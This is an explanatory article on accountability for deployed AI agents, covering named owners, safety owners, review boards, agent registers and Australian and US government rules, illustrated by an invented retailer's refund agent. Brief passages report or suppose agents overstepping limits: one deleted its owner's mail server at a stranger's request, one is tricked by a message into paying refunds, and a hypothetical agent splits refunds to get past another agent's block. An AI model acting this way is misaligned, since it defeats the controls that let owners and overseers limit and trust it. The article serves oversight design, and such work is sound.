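# Named safety owners and review boards for deployed AI agents

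## AI agents, their permissions and who answers for them

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Several sources give organisations that use agents similar advice, which is to name a person who answers for each agent and set up a board that approves what the agent may do. Banks, auditors and computer departments have relied on accountable owners and approval committees for decades. Hardly anyone has studied a board for AI agents directly, so much of the evidence comes from those older settings.

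A 2025 survey of executives by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group found that 35% of organisations already used agentic AI and another 44% planned to deploy it soon. Software vendors add agents to products their customers already have, so an organisation can acquire agents before it has a plan for managing them.

### Agents and permissions

There is no single agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists features that agents commonly share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal set by a user. Most current agents are built around a large language model, with instructions, a memory and a set of tools. The tools let an agent send an email or alter a record itself, whereas a chatbot without tools only produces text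 that a person has to act on.

A permission is a right that someone gives an agent to read, change, send, spend or delete something in a named system. An agent told in its prompt never to issue refunds can still use the refund tool. It may lose the instruction during a long task, or a cleverly worded message may trick it into issuing a refund. If the agent has no permission to issue refunds, the payment system rejects the attempt. IMDA therefore recommends access controls over prompts wherever an organisation has the choice.

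An agent's permissions only partly determine what it can do on its own. IMDA distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and how closely people supervise it. For example, one software agent may be able to read every file to look for a fault but not change any, while another can edit files and browse the web but needs a person's approval at each step. A board that looked only at permissions would rank the second agent as riskier, and might be wrong.

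The example from here on is an invented retailer that runs 300 AI agents. One of them reads order and delivery records, then writes and sends replies to customers. The customer service department now wants it to issue refunds as well. An outside company developed the model, and the retailer's own digital team built the agent on top of it. The finance department runs a separate agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. IMDA uses this pairing to illustrate how agents with different goals come into conflict. The customer agent's mistakes have so far been wrong messages, but once it can issue refunds, they will cost money directly. The agent can also repeat one misjudgement across thousands of complaints before anyone checks.

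Limits on amounts, human approval of large refunds and daily checks would all reduce that danger but not remove it. Someone has to accept or refuse the remaining risk, called the residual risk.

The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it to use. The retailer is the deployer and, since its digital team assembled the agent, also one of the developers. Contracts often use other words. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of agents in software development, uses "provider" for the vendor that publishes a tool and "user" for the customer bound by the vendor's terms, and notes that regulation calls that same customer the deployer. In IMDA's guidance, by contrast, a user is a person who works with the agent. A clause that makes "the user" responsible for supervision may therefore bind the retailer as a company, even if its service staff read it differently.

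### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose the refund agent pays out on a few thousand fraudulent claims. Everyone involved may have a truthful explanation. The model vendor points to terms that leave safe use to the customer. The digital team built what the specification asked for. The manager who approved the agent read a two-page summary with no mention of fraud, and the employee on duty never saw the refunds go out.

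*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because somebody else asked it to, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The owner had not configured access controls. The paper leaves open whether responsibility should rest with the owner, the person who made the request or the organisation that deployed the agent. It also reports that people around the agents tended to treat the owner as responsible, but that the agents did not reliably behave as though they answered to the owner.

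Guidance is clearer about the responsibility of organisations than of individuals. IMDA holds that deployers, and the people who oversee the agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports a similar view among regulators, along with a complaint from practitioners that a deployer can hardly have a person monitor every agent. If a retailer deploys an agent, for example, a rule that the retailer is responsible mainly establishes where a defrauded payment provider or an angry customer should complain, and leaves open which employee should have noticed the problem.

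This problem gets worse over time. During a postal strike, a returns manager might instruct the agent to be generous with anyone whose parcel is late. The agent keeps applying that rule after the strike ends and the manager changes jobs, whereas a human team would probably let it lapse or ask about it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which an agent continues to operate after its owner has died, and warns, citing Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work, that responsibility may become too diffuse to have any force. Microsoft cautions customers about a more ordinary risk, that inactive agents can keep their access long after their purpose has ended.

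Investigators may struggle to establish whether an agent took an action at all. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 43% of organisations use a shared or generic account for agents, 36% give the agent a dedicated identity, and 31% let agents run under a human user's identity. Many do more than one of these. If a refund agent works under a clerk's login, the records show the clerk paying the refunds. Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell the two apart.

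Agents that borrow a person's identity also spread that person's access. Elsayed and Jones interviewed a healthcare practitioner who described how this happens. A colleague with access to patient records creates an agent and shares it, and everyone who uses the agent can then reach the records through it, even though nobody decided to give them that access.

Some organisations have AI agents that are missing from their records. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) also found that 65% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year. According to The Paypers, Token Security commissioned the survey, which covered 418 IT and security professionals. Elsayed and Jones, who interviewed ten people and surveyed 370 executives, work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. Both companies have a commercial interest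 in finding problems, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The surveys cover AI agents directly, which is rare in this field, but they do not show whether organisations with a named owner for every agent have fewer incidents.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, argue that the gap should widen because organisations can increase the work agents do by paying for more computing, but have no similar way to add people with the authority and attention to accept residual risk. The retailer could go from 300 agents to 600 in a quarter with the same few managers signing for them. Wang and Liu present this as a framework that has not yet been tested empirically.

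### Owners and boards

The named owner is the person who answers for one agent's purpose, use and results. For the refund agent, this would naturally be the head of customer service, who wants the agent and will benefit from it.

The safety owner is the named person who answers for keeping an agent's risk within agreed limits and who may refuse or halt the agent. In a small organisation, one person may hold both roles.

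The agent review board is a standing group that decides which agents may run and with which permissions. Many organisations call it an AI governance board or committee. Its work depends on a handful of documents and powers:

| Term | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The document that sets the board's scope, members, powers, procedure and reporting line | Does the board rule on all 300 agents, or only on those that touch customers or money? |
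| Decision rights | A written statement of who may approve, refuse, stop or override | Can the head of customer service overturn a refusal? |
| Agent register | The list of agents with each one's owner, purpose, permissions and review date | 300 entries, if nobody has forgotten any |
| Risk tier | A class that determines how much review a request receives | Paying refunds calls for more scrutiny than looking up a parcel |
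| Stop authority | The power to halt an agent without first obtaining someone else's consent | Who can switch off refunds on a Sunday night? |
| Decision record | A record, written before action, of who decided, on what evidence, and who objected | A file that predates the first refund |

None of these titles is standard. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for managing agents' identities, an "owner" is an optional technical administrator who looks after credentials and settings. Each agent must have a "sponsor", who is accountable for its purpose, and may also have a "manager". In a case that IMDA includes, PwC Singapore has a "use case owner" who remains accountable for responsible use of a report-drafting system. A technology risk team advises on controls, and another team builds and monitors the system.

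The differences are in substance as well as wording. Microsoft accepts a group as sponsor, and IMDA would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a department or a supervising agent. Either arrangement is better than naming no one, but when something goes wrong, someone still has to find out which person was meant to act.

A safety owner's powers matter more than their title. Wang and Liu observe that a chart of roles can record who is "accountable" without specifying whether one person may override another's refusal to accept a risk. They count someone as an independent authority only if the organisation cannot normally waive the need for that person's acceptance. By this test, a safety owner whom the head of customer service can overrule is an adviser rather than an independent authority.

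### Where the arrangements come from

The oldest precedent for limits on AI agents' permissions is separation of duties, the bookkeeping rule that whoever requests a payment should not also approve it. An AI agent that handles refunds is hard to reconcile with this rule, since the same system would judge the complaint and pay the money.

IT departments introduced the change advisory board, a committee that reviews changes to live systems before anyone makes them. An agent review board has the same form, with standing members who consider written requests and decide on them before launch. People disagree about whether change boards prevent failures. The two boards also approve different things, since a conventional program mostly follows fixed logic, whereas an agent's actions develop as it encounters new customers and data.

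The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) released the current three lines model in July 2020 to replace a "Three Lines of Defense" scheme that was more than twenty years old. The model divides duties among those who run an activity, those who oversee its risk, and internal auditors. At the retailer, customer service and the digital team hold first-line roles because they deliver the service and are responsible for managing its risks. Risk, security and compliance staff hold second-line roles, bringing expertise and challenging the first line. Internal auditors, in the third line, give independent assurance and report to both the governing body and management. The named owner belongs to the first line, and the safety owner usually belongs to the second.

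The IIA's *The Three Lines Model* allows an organisation to blend first- and second-line roles, so a small company can give both ownership roles to one person. Internal audit has to stay separate, because nobody can be independent of management while doing management's work. Risk specialists who set limits and make decisions are doing that work, or, in the IIA's phrase, are "in the kitchen making sausages". An agent review board that grants permissions is also doing management's work, so somebody outside the board has to inspect the result. The model is professional guidance for organisations in general, written after the IIA consulted more than 2,000 practitioners. Evidence on whether independent risk functions reduce losses comes mostly from banks.

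### Do agents need new management?

Experts disagree about whether existing management approaches are enough to hold AI agents accountable. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked an international panel of academics and practitioners to respond to the statement "Holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches." MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% of the panel agreed or strongly agreed and 25% disagreed. These percentages reflect the opinions of a chosen group of experts, several of whom work for companies that sell or use AI.

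Those who agreed stressed autonomy, speed and opacity. Jai Ganesh of Harman International argued that human roles rely on much unspoken judgement by both managers and workers, which an organisation has to spell out for an agent as rules and thresholds. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank thought that management models built for work at human pace would miss errors. Yan Chow of Automation Anywhere noted that cause and fault are difficult to prove, and that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system.

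Ben Dias of IAG disagreed, saying that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they cannot fully predict, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring outcomes. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai noted that societies already govern fast and opaque systems such as aviation and algorithmic trading. He suspected that calls for new models are often a way to avoid naming one accountable human, and wrote that governance starts with naming that person rather than with a framework.

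The count is hard to interpret because the statement refers to holding the AI accountable, and some critics objected to that premise more than to new methods. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF, for example, insisted that software cannot be accountable at all. The camps are closer on practice than the figures suggest, since Ganesh's explicit rules would fit within Dias's boundaries. They disagree mainly about how closely an agent resembles an employee. An employee may well question an absurd instruction and can process only so many refunds in a day, while an agent may apply the instruction to several thousand customers by the evening.

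### Four levels of evidence

Evidence that an owner or a board "works" can be separated into four levels. The structure exists on paper if the retailer can produce a board charter and a register naming a person for each of the 300 agents. The retailer uses the structure if minutes and logs show that the board examined the refund request and the owner carried out reviews when they were due. The structure changes decisions if the refund permission is narrower than customer service alone would have made it, arrives later, or is never granted. The structure reduces harm if the retailer loses less to wrongful refunds than it would have without the board. Showing this requires a comparison with similar agents elsewhere, or with the retailer's own earlier record after allowing for other changes.

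## The named owner and the safety owner

A name in the register meets only the first level of evidence. The head of customer service becomes the refund agent's owner in practice by doing work that starts before anyone builds the agent and continues after the retailer switches it off.

### The owner's work, from purpose to retirement

The owner first writes down what the agent is for, narrowly enough that a colleague would notice if it went beyond that purpose. "Improve the customer experience" would cover almost anything, including the more generous refunds that a returns manager ordered during the postal strike, which "Refund customers who are owed money under the published returns policy" would rule out.

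The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), which covers AI in general, sets out a sequence that Australian government teams can follow for this step. Teams describe the problem without mentioning AI, explain how AI would help, consider alternatives that don't use it, and choose measures of benefit that they can check after launch. The retailer's problem might be that customers wait nine days for a refund. A fixed rule that refunds every parcel the carrier reports as lost could resolve many of these cases without an agent.

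Next, the owner requests permissions, and someone else decides whether to grant them. She knows the work, including that most refunds are small and that the agent needs delivery records but not customers' full payment histories. She also has a reason to ask for too much, because a missing permission brings complaints in the first week, while an extra one causes no trouble until something goes wrong. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for the report in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

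The owner then has to accept or reject the residual risk. The Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes residual risk from inherent risk, which is the level of risk with only an organisation's standard controls in place.

Suppose the head of customer service proposes limits of £40 per refund and £5,000 a day, and her staff check the payments every working morning. If fraudsters find a story on a Friday that gets the agent to pay, they could take £15,000 before anyone looks on Monday. Checking on Saturday and Sunday would cut that loss to about £5,000. Lowering the daily limit to £2,000 instead would cut it to £6,000, but honest customers would have to wait on busy days. She should sign beside the figure she accepts, because a rating of "medium" would hide the choice. The figure leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, who may matter more to the business.

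Once the agent is running, the owner reviews how people use it. She reads a sample of the refunds it paid and a sample of those it refused, checks how often it reaches its limits, and removes permissions it has not used. Changes elsewhere should prompt an extra review. For example, the outside company may replace the underlying model, and the agent may then judge the same complaint differently even though the retailer has not changed its permissions.

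When the owner changes jobs, her successor should receive the agent's standing instructions, a list of its known faults and the reasons for its limits. When the agent is retired, somebody has to cancel its credentials, remove its permissions, keep its logs for as long as they might be needed in a dispute, and warn any team that relies on its output. The agent's entry stays in the register, marked as retired, so that an investigator can still find out who was accountable for it two years earlier.

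### What the safety owner adds

At the retailer, the head of customer service benefits from shorter queues, while fraud losses may come out of the finance department's budget. The safety owner might be the operational risk manager, who gains nothing from shorter queues.

A safety owner who covers many agents can also notice interactions between them that no single department would see. Suppose the finance department's agent blocks every refund above £50. The customer service agent might learn to split a £90 refund into three of £30. Each agent's owner would see an agent that stays within its limits.

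The Australian documents describe some of a safety owner's duties but do not use the title. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests but does not require that teams record who may start, stop or deactivate a system in normal conditions, who monitors its performance and safety, and who stops it when only immediate intervention would prevent harm. It advises agencies to spread such roles among several officers where they can, so that responsibility is not concentrated in one person.

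Some organisations prefer to have one person both promote AI and oversee its risks. By July 2026, each Australian government agency had to name a chief AI officer to encourage adoption, in addition to an accountable official for governance. According to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026), the government preferred two people but let smaller agencies appoint one to both roles. IP Australia, which administers patents and trade marks, gave both jobs to its deputy director general. It argued that having two officials would create a dichotomy between driving adoption and answering for risk. The Department of Finance warned that anyone with both jobs would have to manage the tension of being "both advocate and guardian".

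IP Australia has a point, because a guardian with no stake in the benefits can refuse everything with little risk that colleagues will blame them for the missed improvements. But someone who holds both roles has nobody to contradict them when a launch date is close. The retailer could reasonably combine the roles for an agent that looks up parcels and separate them for one that pays out money.

### One owner or several

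The knowledge needed to run the refund agent is spread across several teams. Customer service understands the returns policy, the digital team knows how the agent calls the payment system, and whoever maintains the delivery data knows what "lost" means in a carrier's records. Splitting ownership among business, technical and data roles gives each part to someone who can judge it, so the head of customer service doesn't have to vouch for software she cannot inspect.

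The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) recommends this kind of division for AI agents. Platform teams would own shared controls such as identity, logging and rollback. Risk and compliance staff would set thresholds and decide what evidence a team must produce. Business teams would own the outcomes of each use and handle exceptions.

When ownership is split, a fault can arise that no single owner is responsible for catching. For example, a carrier might start marking every parcel more than two days late as lost. The data owner sees a feed that matches the carrier's definition. The technical owner sees an agent that refunds lost parcels, as the specification requires. Customer service sees more refunds and assumes that deliveries have got worse. All three are right about their own part, but the retailer refunds thousands of parcels that turn up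 the next day.

Organisations differ widely in whom they hold responsible when an agent does something unintended:

| Who is held responsible | Share of respondents in Baron's survey |
|---|---|
| Security or IT teams | 28% |
| Development or engineering teams | 25% |
| Business or product owners | 18% |
| Unsure | 15% |
| Several teams together | 9% |
| The person who set the agent to work | 6% |

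More than half of respondents pointed to technical teams, although a business department usually decides what an agent is for. The question covered teams and roles, so the answers don't measure how many organisations have a named person for each agent. Some of the uncertainty may come from organisations without agents, since Baron reports that 18% of respondents had none in use.

A workable compromise is to divide the tasks but keep one person answerable for the result. The digital team's manager can answer for the agent's connection to the payment system, and the data manager for the delivery feed. The head of customer service answers for everything that neither of them has explicitly taken on. In the carrier example, she would have to find out why refunds had doubled, even if the cause was in data she does not maintain.

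### When ownership is only nominal

An owner needs information, authority and time to do the job, and must face some consequence for not doing it. If any of these is missing, listing an owner in the register does little for the retailer.

Information means that the owner can see what the agent did, including the refunds it refused. Survey evidence on this is mixed. In one survey, 68% of organisations did not answer "very clearly" when asked how clearly they could tell an agent's actions from a person's, a result widely repeated as the share that cannot clearly tell them apart. Baron reports that 69% in the same survey agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it. Strata Identity (2026), a software company that commissioned a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, reports that only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in every environment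 where the agents worked, which is a stricter test.

Authority means the owner can narrow the agent's permissions, pause it, or refuse to launch it. It also includes a claim on other people's time, because an owner who finds a fault but cannot get an engineer to fix it has little choice but to switch the agent off or put up with the fault.

Simple arithmetic can show whether owners have enough time. If twelve managers own the retailer's 300 agents, each has 25, and reviewing each agent for an hour a month would take a manager more than three working days. If the same managers owned 600 agents, it would take more than six. The organisations in the IBM Institute for Business Value's survey, most of them large, expect to run an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027. Few of their managers are likely to have six spare days a month, so owners will need either fewer agents or tools that pick out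 the ones worth reviewing.

The consequences can be modest, but a manager who skips every review should at least hear about it in her appraisal. The retailer should give as much thought to how it treats owners who pause their agents. An owner who pauses refunds in the week before Christmas will miss her service targets, and if the retailer marks her down for that, other owners will learn to leave their agents running.

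### Blame without control

An owner who faces consequences but lacks information, authority or time is in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

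Elish's cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. The Air France pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. In both cases the operators received much of the blame, although designers had shaped what they could see and do. Her argument rests on close readings of accidents in other fields, so it does not measure how often operators are blamed this way and is not a finding about AI agents.

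The retailer could still build a crumple zone by accident. Suppose a member of staff must approve every refund above £40, and there are 400 a day. In an eight-hour shift with no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. When a fraudulent claim gets through, the log shows that a person approved it but doesn't record how fast she had to work.

Senior people may be in a similar position. In a survey of 2,000 technology executives by the IBM Institute for Business Value and Oxford Economics, two-thirds said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control. The survey ran between January and April 2026 and covered 33 countries and regions and 19 industries. Senior managers have always answered for work they do not personally direct, which makes the figure less alarming. It also reflects only the technology executives' view. A head of customer service might complain just as fairly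 that she answers for an agent that the technology department controls.

Before anything goes wrong, deployers can check that each person's powers match what they are accountable for, cap the number of approvals one employee handles in a shift, and record what owners asked for and did not get. If the head of customer service requested weekend checks and the finance director refused to pay for them, the finance director should be accountable for the weekend's losses. An owner who no longer has the means to do the job should be able to hand the role back, and the agent should stop if nobody will take the role.

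The crumple zone idea can also serve as an excuse, since almost any owner could claim afterwards to have lacked control. The fairest test is what the person could have known and done at the time. The head of customer service was not in a crumple zone if she had a daily report of refunds and never opened it.

### Building the agent register

The retailer has to find its agents before the register can connect them to owners. No single log will cover them all, but they leave traces in account lists, software invoices, cloud bills and the settings of products whose vendors have added agents. In the January 2026 survey, Baron found agents working in internal applications at 56% of organisations, in online software services at 49%, in cloud infrastructure at 44%, and on laptops and other devices at 34%. More than two-thirds of the executives in IBM's study said that business units bypass the IT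 department to adopt AI, so the retailer should also ask its departments directly and promise not to punish anyone who discloses an unapproved agent. One search is not enough because new agents keep appearing. According to Strata Identity, only 21% of organisations keep a real-time inventory of active agents.

The retailer must also decide what counts as one agent. A general-purpose assistant that 200 employees use for different tasks could be a single entry or dozens. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out that some agents create subordinate agents and pass tasks and credentials to them, often without anyone assigning responsibility at each step. A sensible rule is to open a new entry whenever the purpose, owner or permissions differ.

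Each agent needs its own identity, meaning an account and credentials that no person or other agent uses. The payment system can then record that the refund agent paid a customer, and apply the refund agent's limits. A separate identity also makes the agent easier to stop. If six agents share one account, disabling it to stop the refund agent also stops the other five, so an employee may hesitate to do it.

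Many organisations have not reached this point. Baron reports that the most common way to represent agents is through an application or "workload" identity, which 52% of organisations use, and that many mix this with the shared accounts and human logins described earlier. Only 18% base an agent's access on the agent's own permissions, while 23% use the permissions of whoever makes the request. Under the second arrangement, an agent may have different powers when the head of customer service makes a request than when a new clerk makes the same one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), a survey commissioned by Oasis Security, found that 78% of organisations had no policy for creating AI identities.

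With the identity in place, the retailer can record the owner and the permissions. The refund agent's entry, with invented names and figures, might look like this while the request for refunds is still waiting for a decision:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and reference | Customer refund agent, CS-014 |
| Purpose | Answer questions about orders; refund customers who are owed money under the published returns policy |
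| Stage | Running for replies; refunds not yet live |
| Named owner | Joan Pryce, head of customer service |
| Safety owner | Martin Hale, operational risk manager |
| Technical contact | Manager of the digital team; an outside company supplies the model |
| Identity | Its own account, which no person or other agent uses |
| Permissions held | Read order and delivery records; write and send replies |
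| Permissions requested | Issue refunds of up to £40 each and £5,000 a day |
| Related agents | Finance department's refund-blocking agent |
| Residual risk | Up to £15,000 in wrongful refunds over an ordinary weekend; nobody has accepted this yet |
| Who can stop it | Either owner; the duty manager out of hours |
| Reviews | Monthly, with the date of the last one |
| Expiry | Permission to refund would lapse after 90 days unless both owners renew it |

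The retailer should regularly compare the permissions in this table with those in the payment system. An engineer who raises the daily limit to £20,000 during a sale may forget to lower it again, and the table will still show £5,000.

Ownership transfers should start in the personnel department, which usually hears first that a manager is leaving. When Joan Pryce gives notice, the personnel system could produce a list of her agents and make her own manager their temporary owner. Her successor would read the decision record and recent reviews, then accept or decline each agent in writing. If nobody accepts the refund agent within two weeks, it could lose permission to pay refunds but continue answering questions.

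An expiry date protects the retailer when someone forgets a review. The agent's permissions lapse, customers will soon complain, and someone will have to decide whether the agent should continue. If the entry has only a review date, the agent keeps its permissions after a missed review. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a stricter version called just-in-time provisioning, in which an agent receives access for one task and loses it automatically when the task ends. The refund agent, for example, could receive permission to refund only a single order. That would limit what a thief could do with stolen credentials, but it would not show whether anyone still wanted the agent, so periodic renewal remains useful.

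Renewal also has drawbacks. With annual expiry, the retailer would have about six renewals a week for its 300 agents, and owners may start approving them without reading them. Survey evidence suggests that many organisations do not keep track of even a simpler task, changing agents' passwords and keys. Baron found that 33% of respondents did not know how often this happened, and 9% said it happened rarely or never.

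### Australia's Standard for accountability

The Australian government requires its own agencies to have owners and registers for certain AI use cases, meaning specific applications of AI to a task. The rules cover AI in general, so most of the systems involved are not agents. They apply to a use case if its failure could cause more than insignificant harm, if it materially influences administrative decisions, if the public may interact with it without human review, or if it uses personal or security-classified data.

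Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, each agency has one or more accountable officials responsible for carrying out the government's AI policy across the agency. They must tell the Digital Transformation Agency when their agency decides to deploy a use case with a high inherent risk. The notice includes the intended application and how the agency arrived at its risk rating. The agency does not need approval to go ahead.

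Each use case the rules cover also has an accountable use case owner. The owner registers it, carries out an impact assessment, monitors it, and repeats the assessment when required. Owners of high-risk use cases must be able to identify and manage the risks themselves, while other owners may rely on someone with the right skills.

The register has thirteen minimum fields. Agencies must enter:

- the use case's name, reference number, description and type of AI technology
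- its lifecycle stage, its domain and usage pattern, and how far the agency has applied the government's technical standard for AI
- the accountable owner's name and email address, and the reason the use case falls within the rules
- the inherent and residual risk ratings, and the date of the latest impact assessment

High-risk entries also need the dates of the last review and the next one. This list is reasonable for a model that sorts patent applications, but it omits an agent's permissions, its identity and the person who can stop it. An official who looked up the refund agent in such a register would learn that it used generative AI and carried, say, a medium residual risk, but not that it could pay out £5,000 a day, unless the description mentioned it. Agencies may add fields, and those that deploy agents should add these three.

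Agencies must share the register with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. This lets the government see where AI is in use and who is accountable for it, which no single agency could work out alone. A six-month interval is much too long for catching faults in an agent, whose permissions may change several times between updates.

The standard lets agencies split accountability and delegate the work. An agency may give the accountable official's responsibilities to an individual or the chair of a body, or divide them among several officials. It may also divide a use case owner's accountability between business and technology areas, and the Digital Transformation Agency recommends that agencies consider this. Owners may delegate their actions to other suitable staff. This flexibility helps small agencies and lets ownership move as a project passes from developers to daily users.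 But it also allows two people to share accountability for a use case when both have delegated all the work. The standard has no rule for matters that aren't clearly assigned to either owner, so agencies would have to write their own.

Compliance results are still partial. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies twelve months from the start of the policy to appoint use case owners and create registers, which makes the deadline 15 December 2026. Information Age reports that all the agencies had named accountable officials, and that 104 of 106 had a chief AI officer by the 1 July 2026 deadline. The number of confirmed chief AI officers, including those in organisations that did not have to appoint one, rose from 56 to 113 in the last two weeks of June. This late rise shows that agencies can name an officer when a deadline approaches, but it is weak evidence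 that the new officers had begun any work.

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audited IP Australia's use of AI in patent work in 2026. IP Australia has used AI since 2018, and the auditors judged its use largely effective, but its AI policy did not specify who its use case owners were or what they were responsible for. Of the 30 AI tools in use, 13 had a completed and endorsed risk assessment, five had a draft and 12 had none on record. The inventory omitted six commercial generative AI tools for which the agency had bought licences.

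IP Australia's difficulties with time and handover are more instructive. An expert panel estimated in August 2025 that it would need six to twelve months to assess tools already in use. By April 2026 the agency had paused that work pending a review of its AI governance. Its policy required further reviews every three to twelve months, depending on risk, but the agency told the ANAO in February that it had not done any and had not yet worked out how to do them. The policy also still relied on an interim committee to monitor it, months after that committee had closed. A committee's duties need a new owner when it closes, just as a manager's do when they leave, but nobody had updated the policy.

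The December deadline had not yet arrived, so these gaps did not breach it, and the auditors did not link them to any harm. None of IP Australia's tools decides the outcome of an application. Other agencies also had work left to do. *Department of Social Services*, a machine-written summary from APS AI Tracker, describes a January 2026 statement in which the department listed most of the policy's requirements as "in development", with due dates running to December.

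New South Wales has separate rules but a similar problem. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* describes a 2026 audit of ten state agencies with significant AI use. All ten kept an AI register, but some of their AI was not on it. Some of the Australian evidence therefore reaches the second of the four levels, since agencies keep registers and assess some of their tools. It does not show whether owners changed any decisions.

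### Whether built-in control reduces incidents

A widely reported figure on harm from AI agents comes from IBM's press release about its June 2026 study, which stated that organisations that build control into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents than those that rely on manual governance (IBM, 2026). An incident meant an unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. Organisations reported an average of 54 incidents in the previous year, and 17% of these were severe enough to take more than four hours to contain.

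The figure provides little evidence about owners in particular, because the IBM Institute for Business Value combined seven features into one governance score: ownership, access controls, monitoring, override mechanisms, risk assessment before launch, rollback procedures and formal governance frameworks. An organisation could score well because its engineers can undo an agent's mistakes in minutes, even if its register of owners is poorly kept.

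IBM's press release also leaves unclear whether the 25% refers to total incidents or incidents per agent. IBM reports that organisations with built-in control deploy 16 times as many agents as those with manual governance. If both figures describe the same group, a 25% reduction in total incidents would mean about 95% fewer incidents per agent, which would be a remarkable result. If the reduction is per agent, the better-governed organisations have about twelve times as many incidents in total. A board would need to know which is meant before using the figure.

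Even a clear comparison would not show what caused the difference. The organisations with built-in control also reported operating margins 18% higher, which suggests that they may be better run or better funded. Good engineers could produce both the controls and the low number of incidents. Companies may also wait until their agents are reliable before they spend money on automating controls. An organisation that monitors its agents closely will also notice incidents that another would miss, which would tend to hide a real benefit of good controls. The institute warns that its associations do not prove direct causality. IBM sells AI systems, governance software and consulting, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies should build control into their technology.

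The retailer could run a better test on its own agents. It could choose 150 of the 300 at random, give them permissions that expire and owners with protected review time, and leave the rest under the current arrangements for six months. It would have to exclude agents that handle money, because it could not responsibly leave them without an owner. It would also need to count incidents the same way in both groups, preferably with someone other than the owners doing the counting.

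## The charter of an agent review board

Joan Pryce has asked to let the refund agent pay customers up to £40 at a time. Before it decides, the retailer has to settle who takes part, what they may decide and what happens if they disagree. A charter settles these questions in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate them while a department is pressing for a launch.

The US government has published rules for boards of this kind, though the rules cover AI in general. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires the major federal agencies to convene an AI governance board within 90 days, and every agency to have a chief AI officer. Both ideas predate this memorandum. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that at least 57 agencies already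 had chief AI officers by July 2024, under the previous administration's memorandum.

Meta has published the bylaws of its Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) draw on those bylaws and on several other company boards to set out the choices in designing a board for a company that develops advanced AI. They reason about which choices would lower risk but do not measure the effects.

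### Scope

The scope clause names the agents and the changes that need the board's attention. People can use one product for work with very different levels of risk, so a list of products does not define the scope well.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, classed a tool that listens to appointments and drafts medical notes as "high-impact". OMB uses that term for AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The label brought testing before launch and closer human oversight. Two general chat tools did not get the label, although staff used them for similar work. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app, the inspectors classed 79 as clinical, and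 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. Department leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because the tools compose new text, which can end up in a patient's record.

The retailer's charter would have the same gap if it listed the refund agent but left out a general office assistant that can also access the payment system. Basing the scope on permissions avoids this, because the board could then rule individually on any agent that can pay money, delete records or change a customer's account, whatever the product's name.

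The clause should also cover an approved agent that takes on new work. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 audit of the US tax authority (the IRS) by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives an example. The IRS developed a tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units now use it to select taxpayers suspected of non-compliance. All three uses shared one inventory entry. IRS officials saw no need for separate entries because the goals were similar, but GAO wanted them so that the agency could weigh the risks in each setting. GAO's approach is safer for a charter because an approval rests on facts about one setting, and an agent used in another department may affect different customers and harm them in different ways.

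The charter also needs to define a pilot, or departments will call every launch one. OMB exempts a pilot from its minimum safeguards only if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified it, and the people affected can opt out where possible. A pilot of the refund agent might be limited to one region and £500 a day for four weeks, after which the permission lapses.

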